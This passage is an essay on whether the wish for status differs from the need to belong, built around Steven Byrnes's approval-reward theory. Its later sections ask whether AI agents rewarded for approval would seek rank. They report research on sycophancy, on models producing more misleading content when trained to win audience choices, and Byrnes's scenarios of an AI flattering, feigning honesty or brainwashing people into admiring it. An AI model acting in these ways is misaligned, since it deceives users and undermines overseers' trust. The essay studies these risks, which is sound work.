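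A third motive is harder to rule out, because status and acceptance bring many of the same benefits. Leary and Gabriel say that relational value gives people access to help, money, influence and opportunities. Anderson and colleagues say that high status brings attention, privileges, influence and scarce resources. They argue that people would pursue status for these rewards even if evolution had not given them a desire for it. The rewards are a good reason to expect people to seek status, but a desire for status based only on them would be derivative rather than fundamental.

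There is some evidence that people want status for more than its practical rewards. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler found in 2004 that people in five countries would give up money for status in the form of applause, which has no obvious practical use. The finding is less helpful in separating status from acceptance, since an audience that claps seems friendly as well as admiring.

The third motive could also be social. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, for instance, has proposed that people have a single inborn drive to have others feel positively about them, which could lead someone to want both affection and admiration. A common source would help explain why people who want one tend to want the other. But two separate motives could also be correlated if, for example, some people care more than others about everything social.

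The evidence so far counts most strongly against the idea that people want status only to be accepted. Choosing between a shared source and two independent motives is much harder, because nobody has run the experiment in the table. A person may also have mixed motives, wanting his colleagues' respect partly so that they will keep him and partly because he enjoys it.

### Where a motive came from and what someone wants now

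The claim that the wish for status comes from the need to belong can be about human evolution, a person's upbringing, or what the person wants now. Psychologists don't always say which they mean, though the claim could be true in one sense and false in another.

Even if evolution favoured a desire for respect only because respected people in prehistoric groups were less likely to be driven out, people who inherited that desire could still want respect for its own sake, as with the wish for friends. They could go on wanting it when they had no fear of exclusion. The second and third premises are about what people want now, so both would be false of such people.

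Anderson and colleagues suggest a different evolutionary history, in which status directly helped people survive and reproduce. They add that many other social species seek high rank, though this is again mainly evidence about dominance. Even if this history is right, a person today could pursue respect only to be accepted.

The purpose of a desire can also change within one lifetime. A girl may work hard at the piano because her parents are more affectionate when she plays well. Twenty years later, she may want admiration from critics she has no wish to meet. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this functional autonomy. One of his examples was a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longed for it after he had grown rich on land.

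If the desire for respect usually develops this way, then Leary and Gabriel could be right about how people come to want status, and Anderson and colleagues could be right that adults want it for its own sake. Experiments on adults can't show whether the desire is innate or learned. It would be more useful to study young children whose parents are equally affectionate whether the children succeed or fail. If these children were as eager for admiration as others, they probably didn't learn to want it as a way of being loved.

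## A theory in which one inborn drive produces both

Byrnes, a physicist by training, has tried to explain how a single inborn reward could lead people to want both affection and admiration. He studies human social instincts partly to judge which, if any, are worth building into an artificial agent. The fullest statement of his theory is *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He is sure of its general picture of the brain but calls its account of particular instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has yet found the brain circuit he proposes.

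### Why status is too abstract to be an inborn goal

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds all of a person's concepts from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has genetically specified wiring and issues rewards. For example, it makes pain bad, and eating good when a person is hungry. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the learning subsystem to an artificial neural network that starts with random settings. Such a network can learn almost anything, and the steering subsystem determines what it must learn.

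It is hard to explain how the steering subsystem can recognise anything that the learning subsystem knows. Suppose Jun tells a woman that Xiu thinks she is cute. She would react very differently if Jun named Fang instead, but in her cortex both pieces of news are just patterns among a vast number of unlabelled ones. No gene can specify which cells will stand for Xiu, because they acquire that meaning only after she has met him. She can't learn when to feel pleased either, because learning requires a signal that marks when the brain got things right. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

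He concludes that status can't be an inborn goal. One of his examples is a man who wants to be a film star, a woman who wants to be a classical musician and a girl who wants to eat at the popular children's table. An observer can see that all three are seeking status, but they want very different things, and none of them needs to know what status is. An inborn drive would have to respond to something much simpler.

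This is a good argument against an inborn concept of status, but it counts equally against an inborn goal of being valued by others, because relational value is just as abstract. The argument also leaves room for a separate drive that responds to some simple sign of respect, such as other people falling silent when one speaks. It limits what an inborn drive can respond to, but not how many such drives people have. Byrnes agrees that there could just as well have been two, three or seven circuits, though he finds it elegant that one might explain so much social behaviour.

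### How another person's pleasure becomes a reward

Approval reward is Byrnes's name for an inborn reward for other people's positive feelings about oneself. Suppose Zoe looks up and smiles at her colleague Omar. On Byrnes's account, the following happens in Omar's brain within a fraction of a second:

1. Crude inborn detectors for faces, voices and eye contact respond, and signal that he is attending to a person.
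2. That signal draws his attention to Zoe and briefly away from the sensations of his own body.
3. Zoe's smile activates patterns that Omar's brain has learned to associate with his own pleasure. Because he is attending to her and not to his own body, the steering subsystem treats the pleasure as hers.
4. If his brain classes Zoe as a friend, her pleasure rewards him. If it classes her as an enemy, her pleasure is unpleasant.
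5. The more alert and physically aroused he becomes on noticing her, the stronger the effect.

Byrnes presents this in diagrams, but a rough formula captures the last three steps:

reward ≈ f × a × p

Here f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, a is arousal from 0 to 1, and p is the other person's apparent feeling, from −1 for misery to 1 for delight. In an example with invented numbers, a friendly boss's mild satisfaction (1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) scores slightly higher than a friendly neighbour's delight (1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24).

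The circuit described so far would reward Omar for Zoe's pleasure even if she were just enjoying a good sandwich and not thinking about him. But Byrnes argues that the detectors respond most strongly when someone meets Omar's eye, turns to face him or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about him. The pleasure he notices is therefore mostly pleasure in him, and he learns to want more of it. According to *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Omar can later enjoy just imagining Zoe's approval, much as someone can be frightened on hearing that there is a spider behind him.

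*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which Byrnes published in July 2026, describes four rewards that the same circuit produces:

| | The other person is a friend | The other person is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Their feelings in general | Sympathy reward: wanting them to be happy | Schadenfreude reward: wanting them to suffer |
| Their feelings about oneself | Approval reward: wanting them to think well of one | Provocation reward: wanting to pick a fight |

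Byrnes thinks that sympathy and the wish for approval come from one circuit but vary fairly independently from person to person. He suggests that this depends on what sets off the circuit. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. He suspects that many autistic people show the opposite pattern, because they notice the distant voice but find eye contact so intense that they avoid it.

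### Whose approval counts most

Praise can change a person's life when it comes from someone he greatly admires, but the same words from an unimpressive stranger may barely please him. Byrnes first explained this by proposing that the reward is proportional to how much one admires the other person. He now thinks the reward depends on how important the encounter feels. A boss's approval matters even to an employee who likes her only mildly, because she can greatly help or harm him.

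Admired people usually have the same effect, partly because their admirers have given them the power to hurt. Byrnes thinks tall people may also have this effect, since anyone who could win a fight is worth paying attention to. He also describes his nine-year-old son, who craved his parents' laughter and admiration but hardly cared about the approval of a four-year-old who idolised him.

### Credit, norms and pride

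Byrnes thinks approval reward directly produces several motives, and that the wish for prestige is only one of them, whereas many writers treat prestige as the goal behind most social behaviour. In his account, people seek credit and avoid blame because others have strong feelings about whoever has just helped or harmed them. They want to be generally liked and admired because others are then pleased to see them. They follow norms because they want to do what their friends and idols think is good, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

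Byrnes thinks pride comes from imagining how one looks to others. A boy whose friends like baggy jeans gets a little approval reward whenever he pictures them seeing him in a pair. The reward is much weaker than the one from real praise, but it's always available, and Byrnes guesses that some people give it to themselves 10,000 times a day. This would also explain why people often obey norms when nobody can find out, much as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may be nervous even if he knows it can't escape.

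Suppose a man tells Zoe good news. If his goal were prestige, he would enjoy telling her because she would think more of him afterwards. On Byrnes's account, he enjoys it because she is pleased with him now. Byrnes admits that both explanations predict nearly the same behaviour. They differ more when someone stands up for a principle even though everyone he knows will scorn him for it. He loses status, but on Byrnes's account he may be acting for the imagined approval of a childhood hero, or even a cartoon character.

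*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives the idea some independent support by arguing that approval and disapproval have rewarded and punished people since early in human history, and so helped to pass on norms. By contrast, Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a set of psychological mechanisms specifically for learning norms, obeying them and punishing people who break them.

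Punishment is the hardest of these for Byrnes to explain. One of his readers pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take punishment as a sign that someone values honesty, so approval reward could keep the practice going but not start it. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for reasons unrelated to approval. For example, if two sisters must share a dinner but one wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each is an obstacle to the other. People learn that anger shows what someone cares about, and can then use it to display their own values. The reader found this plausible, but the explanation requires the brain to reclassify a friend as an enemy, and Byrnes has not worked out how that happens.

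### How the theory changed

Byrnes proposed an inborn status drive in *Valence and social status* in December 2023. He thought a person has high status if people's brains generally respond to the thought of that person as something good. He also thought people find it rewarding to believe that others respond to them this way.

A reader objected that liking someone is different from granting them status. A humble, helpful and clever student may be popular with the whole class without having high status in it, while Barack Obama seems to have high status even among people who dislike him. As the reader acknowledged, the Obama example may reflect power rather than status, but the student example is still a case of acceptance without status.

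Byrnes replaced the essay in June 2024 with *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, in which the status drive became a "drive to feel liked / admired". He said that status-seeking as a whole probably involved at least two inborn drives as well as learned strategies. Later that year he traced the drive to the same circuit as compassion, and in November 2025 he introduced approval reward, which he said also produces credit-seeking, norm-following and pride. By June 2026 he was telling readers that very little of the *Liking / Admiring* essay was still worth reading.

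The drive was therefore for status in the first version, whereas in the latest version status is one of the drive's results. Byrnes says he made the changes because they fit better with everyday experience and with his picture of the brain. The changes make the theory more coherent but don't add experimental evidence for it.

Byrnes has kept dominance separate from the start, using "status" to mean only prestige in the 2023 essay. In 2024, *Social status part 2/2* rejected an inborn drive to lead but proposed a "drive to feel feared" alongside the drive to feel liked or admired. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives this drive a parallel circuit, which responds to other people's fear or submission instead of their pleasure. Such a drive would have been useful to our ancestors, since an animal that others submit to gets food and mates without fighting. In a comment on *6 reasons*,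 Byrnes adds that one type of sociopath has very little desire for prestige, while some sociopaths may strongly desire dominance.

Research on pride fits the division between prestige and dominance. Cheng and colleagues (2010) found support for linking prestige to authentic pride, which people feel about their accomplishments, and dominance to hubristic pride, which is closer to arrogance. But if hubristic pride goes with dominance, imagined approval probably explains only authentic pride.

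### Liking and admiration in one reward

Byrnes's term "liked / admired" combines liking and admiration, which psychologists usually treat separately. He invented it for a positive response to someone as a person with beliefs and wishes of their own. The term applies when a king likes and trusts his adviser but wouldn't say he admires him, though not when viewers like a comic character only because they enjoy laughing at him.

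Combining the two isn't necessarily a mistake, because a single reward can teach people to want different things. A girl whose parents are happiest with her when she makes them laugh may come to want affection, while one whose parents are happiest when she wins prizes may come to want admiration. This extends Byrnes's explanation of why compassion and the wish for approval vary independently. The two girls would probably develop different personalities and answer questionnaires differently, so the different correlates of liking and respect don't refute him.

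The theory less easily explains why neither affection nor admiration makes up for a lack of the other. If both work through approval reward, plenty of admiration should partly compensate for a lack of affection. In the experiments by Mahadevan and colleagues, it did not. However, the experiments measured students' self-esteem, not how much the students still wanted to be liked.

An idea from earlier versions of the theory makes such results harder to interpret. Byrnes suggested that people may get used to being admired and then enjoy it only when they get more than they expect. If approval reward works like this, a man with a devoted family might get used to their affection but still want his colleagues' admiration as much as ever, which would make him look like someone with two separate motives. To rule this out, Byrnes would have to say whether people get used to approval in general or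 only to approval from a particular person.

Byrnes tentatively suggests that people with narcissistic personality disorder become unusually aroused when they receive attention, which would make approval reward stronger. That fits the finding that people who score high on vulnerable narcissism tend to want both acceptance and status more. It doesn't explain why grandiose narcissism is linked so much more strongly to wanting status than to wanting acceptance, though he regards the disorder as different from everyday grandiosity.

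The theory also covers only part of the need to belong. Byrnes thinks loneliness, love and the general interest people take in one another each have their own circuits. Approval reward could make someone want his friends to think well of him, but it wouldn't explain why he misses them when they are away. So even if one drive produces both the wish for affection and the wish for admiration, as Byrnes thinks, the need to belong would still consist of several motives.

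### Is the drive inborn?

Byrnes accepts that the desire for others' good opinion could be universal without being inborn, because people everywhere might have learned that being well thought of brings benefits. He calls this "convergent learning". In *Valence and social status* he gave further reasons to think the drive is inborn: it appears early and reliably, people differ in how strongly they have it, and they can't stop caring about status even when nothing else depends on it.

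A reader replied, "You can't have it both ways", because Byrnes was using both the universality of the behaviour and its variation as evidence for genes. The reader added that young children depend on other people's care, so they could learn very early to notice what others think of them. He also offered himself as a counterexample, because he was aware of no emotions about status.

Byrnes answered that a drive can exist in every culture and still vary in strength among people in the same culture. He supposed that everyone's brain calculates how much status a thought implies, then multiplies the result by a personal factor, F, to get a reward. If F is close to zero, as it may be for the reader, the person doesn't notice the drive. He compared this with hunger, which seems to make some people want food and others, including his own children, cranky instead.

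This shows that universality and variation are compatible, but not that either is evidence for an inborn drive. Learned habits also vary, since people have different experiences. If F can be close to zero, people who don't care about status can't count against the theory.

Byrnes also cites sociopaths, who he thinks show how people behave when they lack the usual social drives and rely on learned strategies. They often try to make others pity them, which is a good way to get favours but a poor way to win admiration. If people sought admiration only because they had learned its benefits, he reasons, more of them would use pity. He offers this argument only as a "maybe", based on a book by the psychologist Martha Stout and two people he has known. The reader suggested that sociopaths might have learned different strategies in traumatic childhoods.

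In 2025 Byrnes added an argument based on how the brain learns. He thinks people want something only if an inborn reward regularly follows it within about a second, or if they have some further goal consciously in mind, as when they go upstairs to fetch a sweater. People who enjoy a compliment usually aren't thinking about its long-term benefits, so, he argues, the feeling of being liked must itself set off an inborn reward. This is his best argument, because it doesn't depend on how common the wish to be liked is. But it assumes that learned pleasure in useful things fades unless an inborn reward keeps renewing it. If habits can survive without that reward, as Gordon Allport thought, people could still enjoy praise they first valued only for what it brought.

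### Status as learned influence

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, thinks people learn to seek status. In his view, inborn drives such as hunger are too easily satisfied to explain most of what people learn. He thinks the brain mainly seeks empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens next. Once children understand that other people are agents, they try to influence those people, and a person's status is a good indication of their influence. Cannell accepts, though, that people have an inborn capacity for altruism.

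Mutual information measures how much knowing someone's action reduces uncertainty about the result. Suppose a woman suggests each of two restaurants equally often, and her friends follow her suggestion nine times out of ten. Before she speaks, there is one bit of uncertainty about where they will eat. Afterwards there is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so her influence is about 0.53 bits. If her friends ignored her, it would be zero.

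This explains why people want to lead, but it explains the wish for respect less well. If the woman's friends disliked her so much that they always chose whichever restaurant she didn't suggest, her influence would be a full bit, because she could get her way by suggesting the one she didn't want. She would have more control than before and much less respect. Cannell could reply that people learn to value respect because respected people have more influence over a lifetime. But then it's surprising that people will give up money for applause, which gives them no obvious control over anyone.

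Learning probably explains part of the appeal of status. Byrnes noted that he would be far more excited to learn that Taylor Swift thought well of him than that a random teenager did. His critic replied that Swift's attention could bring more benefits. Byrnes's theory allows for this, because learning affects whom people find important. But he would say that Swift's approval is pleasant even if no benefit follows.

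### Tests that could separate the accounts

The accounts disagree most clearly about unusual cases in which respect, pleasure and influence come apart.

| Situation | One approval reward | Separate inborn motives for acceptance and status | Learned wish for influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People follow someone's advice but take no pleasure in him | Little appeal | Appeals to the wish for status | Strong appeal |
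| Strangers admire someone they will never meet again | Strong appeal | Appeals to the wish for status | Little appeal, except from habit |
| Someone secretly steers a group's decision | Little appeal, except through pride | Little appeal | Strong appeal |

The first situation is the most useful for deciding between one motive and two. Researchers could have each participant advise a group that always takes the advice. Some groups would thank the adviser warmly, while others would say coolly that the advice was the best available. If participants wanted the cool respect even when it brought no influence beyond the experiment, that would suggest a wish for status that doesn't depend on other people being pleased with them. Researchers would have to check that participants didn't assume the cool groups were secretly pleased with them.

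Byrnes also predicts that extraverts and thrill-seekers should care more about being liked or admired, relative to their compassion, than other people do, if low arousal makes people respond mainly to direct attention. He has not checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction. It would test whether compassion and the desire for approval share a circuit, but not whether the desires to be liked and to be admired do, because it treats those two as one.

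The most direct evidence would come from the brain. Byrnes suggests starting with the cells that detect faces and tracing where their signals go. But the human hypothalamus is very hard to study, and he isn't sure that rodents want to be liked at all. If researchers found the cells behind the drive, they would still need to test whether the same ones respond to both affection without admiration and admiration without affection.

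## Whether an agent could want acceptance and not rank

To make an artificial agent that wants acceptance but not rank, a designer would need to write a reward that doesn't depend on rank. Even then, the agent might come to seek rank.

It is easy, at least on paper, to write a reward for acceptance that ignores rank: the reward is x, the approval an agent receives. Rank would matter if the reward were x − y, where y is the average approval other agents receive, because the agent would then gain as much from reducing every other agent's approval by one unit as from earning one more unit itself.

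Developers already train language models on something like the simpler reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a scoring rule that predicts their choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the usual form:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

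where r is an answer's score. An answer that scores one point more than another should win about 73 per cent of comparisons. People rank the answers, but training then raises the scores of the model's own answers, and a model gains nothing when a different model scores badly.

It is much harder to be sure that the agent won't seek rank, and people may be a discouraging example. In Byrnes's theory, people's approval reward doesn't depend on their own rank, yet it leads them to seek prestige, which is a form of rank.

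If Anderson and colleagues are right that people have a separate desire for status, the human case gives less reason to doubt that an agent could want acceptance without wanting rank, because a designer could leave the desire for status out. Even then, an agent might learn to seek rank because approval is scarce, because some people's approval counts for more, or because rank is useful.

### When approval is scarce

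In an invented example, four AI assistants work in the same office and share an audience with 10 units of approval to give.

| What each agent wants | Units the four need | Units available | Must they compete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units, then it is content | 8 | 10 | No |
| 3 units, then it is content | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| As many as it can get | No limit | 10 | Yes |

If each agent needs 3 units, the audience can satisfy only three of them and has one unit left for the fourth. Rank is still not part of the reward, but an agent now has to finish in the top three to get enough.

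Agents that always want more approval would compete over 1,000 units of it as readily as over 10, because any unit one agent gets is a unit another could have had. They would stop having a reason to compete only if the audience could approve of all of them without limit.

More generally, if n agents are each content with s units, they can avoid competing as long as n × s is no more than the supply. If each agent needs 2 units, a supply of 10 is enough for five agents but not six. A design that works in a small group could therefore fail in a larger one.

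Agents could want acceptance and not rank only if each were content with a fixed amount of acceptance and there were enough for everyone. Human evidence on the first condition is mixed. People and mice seek company less once they have had some, but it's much less clear that people who feel accepted stop wanting more acceptance.

The amount an agent needs might also change. Byrnes once suggested that people get used to admiration and then enjoy only an increase. An agent like that might need 2 units this month and 3 the next. The people in Anderson and Hildreth's survey cared roughly as much about their status relative to others as about its absolute level. If they feel the same way about approval, a larger supply won't satisfy them, because everyone else gets more too.

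A designer doesn't have to copy people, and could set the reward to the smaller of x and 2, so that a third unit of approval added nothing. But the agent would still have to learn this, and would have little chance to if it seldom got more than 2 units in training. It might also store up goodwill in case approval ran short later. Leary and Gabriel similarly describe people as never certain of staying accepted.

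Approval is scarce only in some forms. A manager can be pleased with all four of her assistants, but she can give the next job to only one of them.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this scarce kind of approval. They had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred.

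Training generally made the models more persuasive, but it also made them produce more harmful content. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content, such as misleading claims about a product, and the rate rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and content. The share of one model's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The exception was disinformation in the other model's posts, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. The models produced harmful content despite instructions to stay truthful.

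However, El and Zou rewarded models for winning the audience's choice, so their experiment doesn't show that rivalry returns after a designer has left it out. They also didn't run a comparison in which the audience could approve of both versions, so the dishonesty might come from training a model to please any audience, with or without competition.

### When some people's approval counts for more

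In Byrnes's theory, approval is more rewarding when it comes from someone important. Suppose 2 of the 10 units in the illustration come from the head of the company, and each counts as 3 from anyone else. An agent that always wants more would rather have her 2 units than 5 from other people, so all four agents would compete for her attention. Agents that are content with 2 units could ignore her, because the other 8 units are enough for all four.

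The head of the company might also talk mostly to senior assistants, in which case an agent would have to become senior to win her approval. Byrnes describes something similar among people. Powerful people can choose whom they spend time with, and they enjoy being around those who flatter them. Their subordinates feel an unusually strong pull to please them. Byrnes says he feels this pull himself when he talks to famous people he admires.

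An agent that gave everyone's approval the same weight would avoid this problem. But an assistant probably ought to care more about the person it works for than about a stranger, so a designer may not want equal weights. Fixing a list of people whose approval counts would be safer than letting the weight rise with a person's power, because a fixed list would give the agent no special reason to court the powerful. The agent might still have to compete with other agents for the approval of the people on the list.

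The evidence that humans care so much about the importance of whoever accepts them is mostly anecdotal, and the finding that exclusion by the Ku Klux Klan hurts about as much as exclusion by one's own group suggests the opposite. But that finding comes from a few minutes of exclusion from a game, which may have little in common with a boss's approval over several years.

### When rank is useful

An agent with all the approval it wants may still have other goals, and rank could help it achieve them, just as respect helps people gain friends, influence and resources.

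Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents can form a dominance hierarchy without any reward for rank. They trained agents in groups of six, and each agent learned only to raise its own score. In every round the agents met in random pairs, and each either pressed its claim or yielded. If both yielded, they each scored 0. If only one pressed, it scored 5 and the other scored −2. If both pressed, they each scored −10.

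An agent does better to yield to an opponent that always presses, because −2 is better than −10, and to press one that always yields. In the groups that Rachum and colleagues examined closely, each agent came to dominate or give way to each of the others. The 300 groups settled on 248 different sets of relationships, most of them a simple order from top to bottom. An agent's place in that order seems to have been arbitrary, but an agent that dominated all the others could expect about 5 points a round, while one that yielded to all of them could expect about −2.

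The agents also enforced these orders and passed them on to new groups. The orders depended on the agents recognising their opponents, whose identities were the only thing the agents could observe.

This is good evidence that ranks can form among agents whose reward doesn't include rank, but weaker evidence that the agents sought rank, because each may have learned only which others to challenge and which to yield to. The ranks were also based on dominance, and none of the agents wanted acceptance. Agents that wanted people to like them might behave differently, especially if people disliked seeing them fight.

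To keep an agent from wanting rank for this reason, a designer would have to make sure that rank brought nothing else the agent wanted. That is probably the hardest condition to meet, because almost any agent worth building has work to do, and influence over others usually helps with work.

Wanting acceptance might keep an agent from seeking rank if the people around it disapproved of rank-seeking. Some foragers use disapproval this way when they belittle a successful hunter's meat. But disapproval would also give the agent a reason to seek rank discreetly, as it gives people a reason to hide their wish for status.

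### Tests of rank-seeking in AI agents

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an AI agent rewarded only for approval comes to seek rank. The closest studies are about how language models respond to assigned ranks and how AI agents behave on a social network.

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had pairs of language models rate the sentiment of film reviews, look at each other's ratings and decide whether to change their own. When both were copies of the same model, the one described as a "junior trainee" moved towards its partner's rating in 59 per cent of trials, and the one described as a "senior expert" did so in 24 per cent. But Barkett also told the models whose judgement took precedence, so they may simply have been following instructions. In a pilot study that only described the partners' credentials, the difference was 6 percentage points and not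 statistically significant.

Barkett's experiment measured deference. It gave a model no way to gain or give up rank, so the model's behaviour couldn't show whether it wanted rank.

Moltbook is a social network, opened in January 2026, where only AI agents can post, comment and vote. Agents collect karma, a running total of approval from other agents. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,000 agents during Moltbook's first month and concluded that they respond strongly to approval. Agents with the most karma published about 60 per cent of their posts after their most popular one, compared with about 35 per cent for agents with much less karma. But an agent that keeps posting has more chances to collect karma, so the posting may explain the karma.

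Feng and colleagues also found that 71 per cent of agents drifted further from their stated personas after their most popular post. This too may have little to do with approval, because agents tended to drift from their personas over time anyway.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same network. In their analysis, agents ignored community feedback and no lasting leaders emerged.

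Approval on Moltbook is very unequal, but the agents may not be competing for it. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 1 per cent of agents received 43.5 per cent of all upvotes. Karma was almost uncorrelated with activity (0.05), and the agent with the most karma had posted only four times. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), accounts that joined early received a disproportionate share of attention. It also suggests that models trained to be agreeable may be less inclined to challenge the top-ranked accounts, which would let inequality grow even if no agent sought rank.

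A more general reason for caution is that most of the group effects reported among language models disappeared or reversed under proper controls, according to an audit cited in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026). In the paper's own experiment, eight agents split into two arbitrarily named groups shared out points. Their favouritism seemed to come mainly from copying what they had seen others do, not from loyalty to a group.

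A proper test would train agents on approval alone and then offer them a choice between more approval and a higher rank among other agents, much as Anderson and Hildreth did with people. At first, approval would be plentiful, everyone's approval would count equally, and rank would bring no other benefit. The researchers could then vary each condition in turn to see which change made the agents compete.

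Language models would be awkward subjects for such a test because they start by learning to predict human writing, which is full of people who want to come first. They might seek rank by imitation, whatever the designer rewarded.

### Would acceptance alone be desirable?

Even if a designer managed to prevent rank-seeking, an agent that wanted acceptance could cause other problems. For example, it might flatter people so that they would accept it, whether or not it had a rival.

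Byrnes imagines a future AI that learns the way the brain does and is at least as capable as a person. He expects that it would tell people what they wanted to hear if it wanted their immediate approval, but he thinks it would try to take control and change what they approve of if it wanted their approval in the long run. In his most extreme example, an AI that wants admiration brainwashes people into adoring it, then alters their brains so that they can adore it even more.

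Byrnes thinks approval is a poor way to teach an AI honesty. If an AI learns from the approval of a man called Hugh, it may be honest on some of the occasions when Hugh approves and dishonest on others, so those occasions have his approval in common, not honesty. Byrnes also expects an AI to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react immediately to how it comes across.

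Current language models have a milder form of this problem, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model agrees with users when it should correct them, or praises them too much. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on human approval makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30 per cent of the time before training, and agreeing scores one point more than correcting the user. In their analysis, ideal training multiplies the weight of each answer by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If β is 1, the model will agree

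(0.3 × e) ÷ (0.3 × e + 0.7) ≈ 54 per cent

of the time. If β is 2, the figure is 76 per cent. A model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time before training would still agree less than 3 per cent of the time with β at 1, so a model that is already confident of the facts is much harder to corrupt. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in score were common and predicted how the models' behaviour changed.

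This mechanism requires people to prefer agreement, and that preference may be weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. In the collection with the largest difference, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. In the collection with the smallest difference, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. The preference was often strongest when the user was right, and a model should agree in those cases.

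People's choices also varied with the setting. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to a public website for comparing models favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, but people in a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

The two studies are compatible, because hard training can magnify a weak preference. In the example above, an advantage of half a point with β at 2 has the same effect as an advantage of one point with β at 1. But sycophancy also has sources other than human approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a profile of the user appeared just before the question. Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy begins before training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training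 Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found it at that earlier stage and another that did not find it in OpenAI's models.

A language model can learn that agreement scores well without caring what anyone thinks of it, so the research does not show that models want approval. It is still relevant to designers because it shows how rewarding approval can produce flattery even when the reward has nothing to do with rank.

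Making the agent content with a limited amount of approval would only partly help. Once it had its 2 units, it would have no reason to flatter anyone for a third, but it might still flatter people to get the first two. A wish for lasting acceptance might work better than a wish for approval of each answer, since a good friendship can survive disagreement. An assistant that wanted to keep someone's trust for years would have a reason to correct that person today. But it would have a long-term goal that depended on the person's feelings, and Byrnes considers such goals the more dangerous kind.

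Despite these worries, Byrnes thinks human social drives are worth exploring. People sometimes act well, so something in human motivation must be able to produce good behaviour. He also thinks sympathy would be dangerous on its own. An AI that cared only about how people felt might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval reward counteracts this because it leads people to respect one another's preferences and to take pride in following norms.

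Pride matters most to his argument because it doesn't always depend on what real people think. Someone who wants to be worthy of a cartoon hero can't manipulate the hero into approving of them, since the hero doesn't exist. An AI with this kind of pride might be honest even when it could easily deceive everyone.

Byrnes isn't sure that pride would survive in an AI far more powerful than the people around it. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him, but a powerful enough AI might know that nobody could catch it. But on reflection, he thinks his honesty has more to do with how he sees himself than with fear of getting caught. He concludes that an AI could have motives that persist despite such an imbalance of power, but only if its designers set it up the right way.

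He would prefer to start with an AI that dislikes being confused and enjoys understanding things. It would come to admire others who care about the truth, and then take pride in being honest itself. He would still have it want some approval from real people, partly because wanting approval can support respect for democratic fairness. He expects the plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

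Byrnes says we probably don't want AIs that seek status. He suggests preventing spite by designing the AI to treat everyone as a friend. His theory offers no equally simple way to remove the wish for prestige, because that wish comes from the same reward as the pride he hopes to keep.
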